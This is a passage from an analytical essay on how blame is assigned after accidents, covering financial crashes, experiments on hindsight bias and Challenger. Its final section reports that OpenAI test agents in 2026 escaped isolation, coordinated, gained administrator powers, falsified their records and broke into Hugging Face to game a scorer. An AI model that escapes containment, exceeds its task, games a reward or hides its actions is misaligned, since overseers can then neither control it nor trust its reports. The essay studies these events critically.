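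Aldrich and colleagues also found, as nobody had reported before, that some off-exchange trades in SPY were reaching the public price feed late and unlabelled. The feed therefore jumped between current and old prices. On 6 May there were 878 quarter-second intervals in which prices differed by more than 50 cents, while no other day they checked had more than one. The late reporting began at 2:42:45, close to the start of the steep fall, and cleared up at about the time prices recovered. Late data might have frightened firms into withdrawing, as Berman's interviews would suggest, or heavy trading might have made the data late. They left the question open.

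Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen looked at the links between markets instead. They estimated that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the lowest point, and did not fully resume until 2:53. Normally, when a trader sells the E-mini heavily in Chicago, arbitrageurs buy it there and sell SPY in New York, so buyers in both markets absorb the selling. When the arbitrageurs stop, only the E-mini's own buyers are left to absorb it. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the arbitrageurs had reached the limits on how much they could hold, after buying futures throughout the fall.

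The Brady report traced many of the problems of October 1987 to the failure of separate exchanges to act as one market. This is the best-supported finding from that crash. Miller's committee disputed much else in the report but agreed that trading was most chaotic when the arbitrage link between them broke.

### Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. Sarao's program placed large sell orders a little above the current price and moved them whenever the price came near. On 6 May 2010 these orders were worth up to $200 million and made up between a fifth and nearly a third of all visible sell orders. He made about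 $879,000 that day.

The first analyses missed Navinder Sarao partly because trading records leave out cancelled orders. The 2010 report also summarised unfilled orders, but those summaries did not make clear the imbalance that the authorities later blamed on him.

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and he agreed to give up about $12.9 million. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison and a year of home confinement. He admitted deceiving other traders, but neither offence required prosecutors to prove that he had caused the crash, so his conviction does not settle whether he did.

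There are good reasons to doubt that he did. He cancelled the orders at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues found similar imbalances on several days in late April and early May, when the market did not crash. They also estimated how far such orders move prices by comparing, over 34 trading days, the surplus of sell orders at each price level with the change in price over the next five seconds. Sarao typically placed 600 contracts at each of four levels, or 2,400 in all. By their estimate, that would lower the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of 1%). The market fell by about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as much.

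The government's expert, Terrence Hendershott, had found that such imbalances had a significant effect, though on the academics' figures most of the statistical significance came from the day of the crash. The data would show the same pattern if prices had fallen for some other reason while Sarao happened to be spoofing heavily. Still, an average over 34 days may understate the effect of his orders on a market that was already close to breaking down. The academics accepted that they could not rule out that a program had treated his orders as a warning and stopped buying, but argued that even then he could not have foreseen the result.

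The CFTC alleged that Sarao had contributed to an imbalance of orders, and that this imbalance was one of the conditions behind the crash. This was a more modest claim than the headlines about the man who crashed the market.

### Trigger, amplifier and vulnerability

Separating three kinds of cause makes much of the argument about both crashes easier to follow. A trigger is the event that starts a fall in prices. An amplifier turns a small fall into a large one. A vulnerability is a condition, often present for months or years, that allows the other two to cause so much damage.

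| | October 1987 | 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Trade figures and the takeover tax bill | The 75,000-contract sale, on the official account |
| Amplifier | Portfolio insurance, and selling in anticipation of it | Fast traders reselling contracts; firms withdrawing |
| Vulnerability | High share prices; more insured funds than buyers could serve; weakly linked exchanges | Few buy orders after a bad day; dependence on arbitrage between many exchanges |

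In the worked example of portfolio insurance, the trigger is the first 1% fall, the amplifier is the rule that makes funds sell, and the vulnerability is the shortage of buyers that makes each sale push prices down so far. With *k* at 0.9, removing any one of them would prevent most of the 10% fall, so none has a fixed share of the blame, as with the Uber crash.

Transaction records could not settle the matter because they show who sold what and when, while *k* depends on what would have happened if somebody had sold less, which nobody can test. Investigators can therefore stop at the kind of cause that suits their purpose, as Rasmussen and Hollnagel would expect. CME Group blamed bad news from Europe and recommended changes mainly to the stock exchanges. Prosecutors concentrated on Sarao rather than the shortage of buyers because they need someone to charge.

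The trigger is probably the least useful of the three to identify for preventing another crash, because large sales and bad news will always occur. Regulators mostly acted on the other two. Within weeks of the 2010 crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. The pause gives buyers time to return, whatever caused the fall.

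### Knight Capital: a cause found in a day

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, began sending mistaken orders when the market opened at 9:30. In 45 minutes it made about four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost about $460 million, and a rival later took it over. By the next day Knight had announced that newly installed trading software was responsible, and nobody has seriously disputed that explanation.

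The SEC published the details in October 2013. Knight had put new code on the computers that sent out its orders, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the computer the technician missed, the setting switched Power Peg on again. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of an order had been filled, and had not tested Power Peg afterwards, so it kept buying and selling indefinitely.

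Knight's failure was easier to attribute because all the wrong orders came from one firm, which could inspect its own computers and had a strong reason to do so, since it was losing about $10 million a minute. The orders were also wrong by Knight's own standards. Waddell & Reed's program and the portfolio insurance models did what their users had asked, so people have to argue about whether the users should have asked for it.

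Knight's staff accidentally tested which code was at fault. Seven computers had the new code and worked properly, while the eighth had the old code and sent mistaken orders. Thinking the new code was to blame, staff removed it from the seven, which then started sending mistaken orders too. This was very expensive, but it left little doubt that the old code was the cause.

Knight's failure also had a brief precursor. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed those messages as alarms. The SEC fined the company $12 million for lacking adequate controls, so responsibility again extended beyond a technician's mistake. But everyone who argued about the controls agreed on what had caused the failure.

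### The audit trail

At the end of May 2010 the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that would track every order in American shares and listed options from when a customer placed it until it was filled or cancelled. Berman told an industry audience that with such a system he could have explained the crash "a few months ago".

The audit trail took far longer to build than the crash had taken to investigate. The SEC ordered the exchanges to create the system in July 2012 and approved their plan in November 2016. The first contractor fell behind and lost the job in 2019, and brokers began reporting in 2020. Opponents objected to the cost, which had reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and to the government collecting investors' personal details. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors. That July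 a federal appeals court struck down the system's funding arrangement. At the start of 2026 the audit trail was still operating, but with a narrower scope and unsettled funding.

The Consolidated Audit Trail should save investigators most of the three months that the SEC's team spent assembling share data in 2010, and it would include cancelled orders like Sarao's from the start. But it does not cover futures, and the records people have argued about since the 2010 crash are the E-mini futures records, which the CFTC had in full within weeks.

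## Experiments and share prices as evidence of how people assign blame

Some of the disagreement over the crashes of 1987 and 2010 probably comes from how people judge rather than from the evidence. Psychologists can study this by giving randomly chosen groups versions of a written account that differ in one detail, then comparing the groups' verdicts.

### Hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment. About 370 students at two Israeli universities read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible endings. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the ending, and told each of four other groups that a different one had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been.

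Working from the same passage, students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57%. Believing that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate of their chances from 21% to 38%. Across all the events, hearing that something had happened raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. For example, students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

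Raising an estimate after learning the ending isn't necessarily a mistake, because a Gurkha victory is some evidence that the Gurkhas were stronger than they looked. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, and knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. Another 94 guessed what uninformed students had answered, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. This is the error that matters to an inquiry, because an inquiry has to decide what people should have foreseen.

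Learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people assigned to it. Someone who would have given the danger in Bert Dunn's memo a 5% chance of causing an accident might, after Three Mile Island, think that 10% had been the reasonable figure. At the largest ratio Fischhoff found, 3.5, the figure would be about 16%. That is a real distortion, but it would not by itself make a remote danger look obvious. The effect is well established. Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, in fields as different as medical diagnosis and labour disputes.

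### Judging a decision by its result

People can also judge a decision by its result even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, a successful outcome raised ratings by 0.70 points, or about 12% of the scale's length.

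The students may have suspected the unlucky physicians of some carelessness that the story left out. Baron and Hershey addressed this possibility with an experiment on gambling, in which 40 people knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome changed ratings by an average of 9.9 points in that experiment, but by only 2.9 points on the same scale in another experiment, which gave medical cases to 29 participants.

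Baron and Hershey asked eight of the first 20 students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the outcomes, but the ratings of all four showed the bias. Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found the effect again with 692 online participants (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey give the example of a space shuttle accident, where outsiders who know nothing else about how people made the decisions can fairly guess at first that the decisions were bad. The makers of a new technology know far more about it than anyone else, so the public often starts with this guess. The guess should carry less weight once an inquiry has established what the makers knew, but the experiments suggest that people keep using it.

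### When a person and a car both err

Neither bias applies only to operators, since a crash makes a designer's choice look worse as well as a pilot's. Awad et al. (2020) tested whether people blame one more than the other. They described cars with two drivers, one that drove and one that monitored and could override the first. Either could be a person or a machine. In the main story, the car was heading for a pedestrian, neither driver did anything, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

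*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, gives the combined average blame scores. When a machine drove and a person monitored, as in Uber's test car, the person scored 73 and the machine 57. When they swapped roles, the person scored 78 and the machine 53. When machines filled both roles, each scored about 68. A machine therefore got 11 to 15 points less blame because it shared the car with a person. Participants had rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the difference.

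The difference disappeared when only one driver made a mistake. If the car was on a safe course and the monitor steered it into the pedestrian, the monitor scored between 81 and 87, whether human or machine. The 737 MAX accidents began in a similar way, because the plane's software pushed the nose down in normal flight. But the pilots then had a chance to respond, so people could say that both made an error.

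The size of the effect when both drivers erred varied a great deal between the five studies:

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, recruited online | Short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382, recruited online | Short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389, recruited online | Story in which the car must hit one person or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
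| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

Study 5 is the most informative because its sample matches the American public. It repeated Study 4 but found an effect three-quarters smaller. That drop is too large to be due to chance, and the type of story can't explain it because both studies used the same type. The human was still blamed more in 33 of 40 demographic groups. Awad and Levine argue from this pattern that juries would tend to let manufacturers off, so federal safety standards may be necessary. A gap of 2.6 points out of 100 is thin support for such standards, though there may be other good reasons for them. The participants also read about a crash they knew was invented, whereas jurors hear lawyers and experts and argue with one another.

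### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people like Uber's test driver to a car's crumple zone, except that they absorb blame instead of force and protect the machine instead of the people inside. Elish based this interpretation on accident histories and press coverage, and ran no experiments.

Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. After investigators reported on Air France Flight 447 in 2012, American news stories led with the pilots' confusion. One of them mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known its speed sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Soon after the Tempe crash, the local police chief said Uber would probably turn out not to be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

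Elish's best argument is that American regulations leave only the pilot to blame when a handover from autopilot goes badly. They make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An autopilot that does so has officially worked, even if the handover then fails.

The final verdicts fit the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. The Kemeny Commission spread responsibility for Three Mile Island widely, and in 2026 the French appeal court held Airbus and Air France solely responsible for the Flight 447 crash. Elish partly allows for this by predicting that moral crumple zones will form mainly soon after a well-publicised accident. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine. The press blamed the computer because the accidents became public nearly two years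 after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault.

The experiments found lower blame for a machine that shares a car with a person, as Elish's idea predicts, though in the representative sample the human got only slightly more blame. When only the machine erred, the human beside it scored just 19 to 24, which counts against a general version of the idea. People in fully automated cars scored about 30 although they had no part in the driving. This is weak evidence for the idea, because the makers of ordinary cars scored between 18 and 36 when a human driver killed someone, so participants seem to have given a little blame to everybody involved. The work on hindsight and outcome bias doesn't bear on the question because it never compared blame for an operator with blame for a designer.

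All these experiments used mostly lay participants, who read a page or less and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Accident investigators are specialists who may spend a year on one crash, which could correct some of these tendencies. The participants also had no company or ministry to protect, and such interests did much to shape the official accounts of Windscale and Chernobyl.

### Share prices after the loss of Challenger

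Traders do have something to lose by blaming the wrong party. The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, during trading hours in New York, and its four main contractors all had listed shares. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, reconstructed what happened to their prices:

| Company | Role | Share of sales to NASA | Change from 11:30 to 12:36 | Change over the day |
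|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | −6.0% | −11.9% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | −8.1% | −3.3% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | −1.8% | −2.5% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | −4.8% | −2.1% |

The presidential commission reported on 9 June, 132 days after the accident. It found that the seals Vaughan describes, in a Morton Thiokol booster, had failed because they lost their resilience in the cold.

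By the close of trading the market had clearly singled out Thiokol, but the evidence is weaker for Maloney and Mulherin's conclusion that it had identified the responsible company within minutes. At 12:36 p.m. Martin Marietta's shares had fallen further than Thiokol's. The evidence for the earlier time is that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol at 11:52 because there were too many sellers, while the other three companies' shares went on trading. But Thiokol was normally the least traded of the four, so a similar rush to sell all four could have overwhelmed the market in Thiokol first. The 52,500 shares that changed hands before the halt were about half a normal day's trading for Thiokol, but would have been only 15% of one for Lockheed.

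Comparing the market with the commission also overstates the market's lead. On 3 February, within a week of the accident, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that NASA seemed to be narrowing the cause to a booster. The mechanism was public by 11 February, two weeks after the accident, when the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, showed that the seal material lost its resilience when cold. The commission spent the remaining months on matters that a share price cannot settle, including how NASA came to launch. It also found fault with NASA, which has no shares, so share prices could not have reflected that part of the blame.

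Thiokol depended more on NASA than the other contractors did, so a delay to the shuttle programme would have hurt it more. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this would explain a fall of about 4.5%, leaving more than seven percentage points of the drop unexplained. They also note that the company lost about $200 million in market value, close to what the accident eventually cost it. But $150 million of that cost is their estimate of the profit on a contract Thiokol stopped bidding for, assuming a 10% profit margin.

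Luck could explain part of the result. The blog post *efficient markets and challenger* (2016) simulates four share prices that receive the same shock and then move at random, and argues that the real prices look no different. This is hard to accept for the whole day, because Thiokol fell nine points more than the average of the others. That gap was about five times the usual daily variation in its price, although prices were moving far more than usual that day. Chance is a better explanation of which company traders singled out, since if they had merely needed a culprit, they would have had a one-in-four chance of picking the right one.

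Inside knowledge is at least as plausible an explanation. Thiokol's engineers had recommended postponing the launch because of the cold, and three months earlier the company had asked a meeting of automotive engineers for help with its seals. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported sales by Thiokol insiders that day, but junior managers and engineers did not have to report their trades. Anyone who did sell on such knowledge gained little, since all the sales between the explosion and the trading halt avoided losses of only about $114,000. Maloney and Mulherin admit that they can't tell who brought the information to the market. If it came from people who knew about the seals, the share price only reflected what some engineers already believed, and other investors had not worked out the cause for themselves.

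The last difficulty is that people may write about such cases only when the market turns out to be right. The personal-finance site HumbleDollar (2021) notes that supporters of efficient markets often cite Challenger, and considers it the exception rather than the rule. Suppose that markets could pick the right company nine times in ten. A correct choice among four companies would then favour that theory over luck by 3.6 to one (0.9 ÷ 0.25). But if people report only the correct choices, every reported case will show one under either theory, and the ratio falls to one. Maloney and Mulherin do cite earlier research on airline crashes in which share prices also seemed to reflect fault. A proper test would take every accident that involved several listed suppliers and compare the company whose shares had fallen furthest by the close with the one that investigators eventually blamed.

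## Two disputed AI cases of 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion and the Minab school strike

Two events of 2026 involved many more parties than the car with two drivers in the blame experiments, and people still disagree about who or what was responsible for either event. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In February, on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Officials later told reporters that military staff had relied too much on AI software when preparing the attack.

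An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, so early descriptions of the July intrusion gave little idea of its size.

### The signs before the breach

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to find out. A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the following dates:

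| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system, which they shut down |
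| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
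| 21 July | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore recognised the breach nine days after it began, and about 55 days after the first sign that its agents were getting out of control. Hugging Face had contained and announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI knew whose agents were involved.

A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert there was weaker evidence of trouble than it would have been elsewhere. The advice of 27 June was therefore less careless than it now looks. The crew at Three Mile Island had a similar problem, because the pipe whose heat could have warned them of a fault was nearly always hot.

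The evidence of 5 July was harder to explain away, because agents had gained an administrator's powers over a system they were only meant to use. Responders treated this as a security hole to repair. They blocked the routes they knew about, and the next day they reported the flaw to the software's supplier. Testing resumed the day after that, and on 8 July agents got back onto the internet by another route. The Abell Committee made much the same mistake with the Comet, fixing every fault it could think of and letting the aircraft fly again before anyone had found the cause.

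OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board in early July, or understand why the messages mattered. Another team had seen agents using it in May. This is the pattern Turner described, in which different people each hold part of a warning. Some invented numbers show how much that can matter. Say that the odds of a serious loss of control start at 1 to 99 and that each of three signs triples them. Someone who knows of one sign puts the probability at about 3%, while someone who knows of all three puts it at about 21%. (The calculation treats the signs as independent, which they probably weren't.)

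The company also conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Fischhoff's experiments are a reason to treat that judgement with caution, but an administrator-level break-in was not a trivial sign even at the time.

### From one intruder to 1,200 agents

When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July, it said Hugging Face had contained "an AI agent" and attributed the intrusion to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Hugging Face, which recovered about 17,600 actions in its own reconstruction, still described an agent driven by OpenAI's models, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

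Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI staff disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. The full numbers came out on 26 August, when OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation were published. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

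Nobody had to withdraw the earlier descriptions, because the number of models was still two. Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems, so it had no way to count the agents behind it. The larger number changes the interpretation because an attack on another company by one agent might be a fluke, but 700 agents are too many for that explanation. The agents did not make 700 separate decisions, however, since they were reading one another's messages and many joined an attack that was already under way.

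The figure of 1,200 is probably the more reliable of the two, because it comes from a simple text search of OpenAI's records, which found 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. Deciding which of those agents took part in the attack required judgement. By either count, they were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests.

The accepted motive also changed. OpenAI wrote in July that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers. But the agents expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI wasn't running that check.

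### Three researchers and six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed with the company on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The agreement left out:

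- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how well the company had investigated, and what it planned to change
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern

The signs seen in May fell outside the period under review. The advice of 27 June came within that period, but the review's questions did not cover it. As a result, nobody independent of OpenAI has published an examination of the decision that might have stopped the test two weeks before the breach.

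The researchers also had no access to the main model, which had driven about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the researchers from rerunning the model with one factor changed, which is one of the better ways to find out why a model acted as it did.

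OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work, and it limited the report to thirty word-for-word extracts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings, but admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. The Kemeny Commission didn't have this weakness, because a president had appointed it and it didn't need another invitation from the nuclear industry.

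The evidence limited the investigation in two further ways. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. The agents had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. The researchers estimate that more than 7% of the transcripts contain some false entries. As far as they could find, these were all small, obvious tests. Asseline's supporters alleged that somebody had tampered with the recorder at Habsheim, but the evidence went against them. In the OpenAI case, the agents certainly tampered with some records, though the full extent is uncertain.

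Wijk and colleagues nevertheless think their records are complete enough to support their account of the order of events, which models took part, and how the agents worked together. They also think the records support their finding that agents joined the attack while recognising that it lay outside their task. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that the records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages and a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They are less sure of the individual stories that GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised for them.

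Forlini criticised OpenAI's report for leaving out the exact instructions it had given the agents, and noted that it contained less technical evidence than the one Hugging Face had published in July. OpenAI did not answer her question about the instructions. According to the outside researchers, the instructions made clear that agents should use only one specified method and that any other would fail the test.

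### Knowing misconduct, weak safeguards or training

People have explained the intrusion in three ways. The first is misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts against what its developer or user intended knowingly rather than by mistake. The agents had clear instructions, wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and tried to hide their actions from the scorer. This is strong evidence, but agents that reached the message board also received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have taken for instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances. An agent that joined the attack because it thought it was following an order would still have acted wrongly, but for a different reason.

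A second explanation is that OpenAI's safeguards were at fault. The company ran the tests without protections that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the monitoring in its products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It offers this as reassurance about those products, but it also means that the company already had a tool that could have caught the problem and wasn't using it where the models were most dangerous. Testing a model's hacking ability is a good reason to switch off whatever stops it from hacking, but not to switch off monitoring, which can be done without limiting the model.

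The third explanation is that the software did what OpenAI had optimised it to do. OpenAI wrote in July that the models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. It had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It then gave many agents tasks they could not complete, since the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into by the permitted method. OpenAI classes the result as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers never intended.

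Some of OpenAI's figures support this. Forlini reports that the hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. A hard task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 0.22) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 0.78) ≈ 47

That difference is too large to ignore, but impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 6,000 had impossible tasks, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. Many of the others may never have come across it, so we can't tell from these figures how many would have refused to join.

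The three explanations are compatible. Training can explain how a model came to break its instructions knowingly, and weak monitoring can explain why nobody stopped it. As with the Uber crash, changing any one of several things would probably have prevented the outcome, so choosing between the explanations largely means deciding who should have acted. I would attribute the outcome mainly to weak safeguards. Developers run such tests because they can't yet be sure what their training has produced, and OpenAI had three warnings from this system before 11 July.

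### Lawsuits over the intrusion

Hugging Face had the clearest grievance but did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, Hugging Face named the injury and claimed a remedy.

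The first lawsuit came in September from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit that the agents had not attacked. The group argued that it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educating people about the incident, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The harm looks indirect, but courts will eventually have to decide whether California's computer crime law, which forbids intentional access without permission, applies when an AI system gains access that nobody at its developer intended. The group's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that the law should not stop applying just because an AI system did the act.

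California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. In a statement, he called it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 of them public. Those were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

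One of the alleged incidents took place on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting such events but was still slow to stop them.

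The state is asking for a court order and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, so the order matters far more to OpenAI than the money.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Lord Cohen accepted a similar defence from de Havilland, which had followed the practice of its whole profession. The defence is weaker for OpenAI, because de Havilland had a test result that seemed to show its cabin was safe, whereas OpenAI had an alert, an outage and a compromised system.

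### Whether it was a first

Delangue called the intrusion "possibly the first of its kind", and OpenAI called it unprecedented. Two months earlier, METR had published a report on the risks from AI agents, for which it collected cases of agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 such cases. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and did something to conceal it, and in five the concealment might have fooled a user who looked more closely.

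None of the 44 involved an agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, and METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught them all. They are precursors, milder events with the same fault. The fault was therefore known before July, as the stuck relief valve was before Three Mile Island, but an attack on that scale against another company was new.

The list can't show how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. That is probably more because Anthropic publishes a lot about its models than because they behave badly. Two companies anonymously supplied at least one of the remaining two cases. METR warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much worse incidents, so "first"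 can only mean the first publicly known.

The July intrusion has a good claim to be AI's first major failure under the definition used for the Comet, which is an event that puts the technology itself in question. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the intrusion as the most serious incident the company had found, and slowed the company's AI development in September.

### Whose missile hit the school

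The first dispute over the Minab strike was about who had fired. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). In public, the Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. On 6 March, Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible.

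The death toll was also disputed. Iranian officials gave figures between 168 and 180. A journalist interviewed for Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) doubted them, partly because local people had mentioned 65 dead boys at what was supposed to be a girls' school. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives a later count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, of whom 73 were boys. By that count, the early totals were too high, but the reports of dead boys were correct.

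Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a formal investigation on 13 March and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Central Command, which had carried out the strike, appointed the investigating officer but chose a general from outside the command. The command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, linked the impact to an American attack when he addressed the House of Representatives in May. Yet, according to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump told Fox News on 14 July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to explain the strike. Two days later The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

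In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and wrote that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, saying it had achieved nothing for human rights. Officials said that month that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had published no findings by 27 November, 272 days after the strike. The Kemeny Commission published its report on Three Mile Island 216 days after the accident.

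### How far AI was to blame

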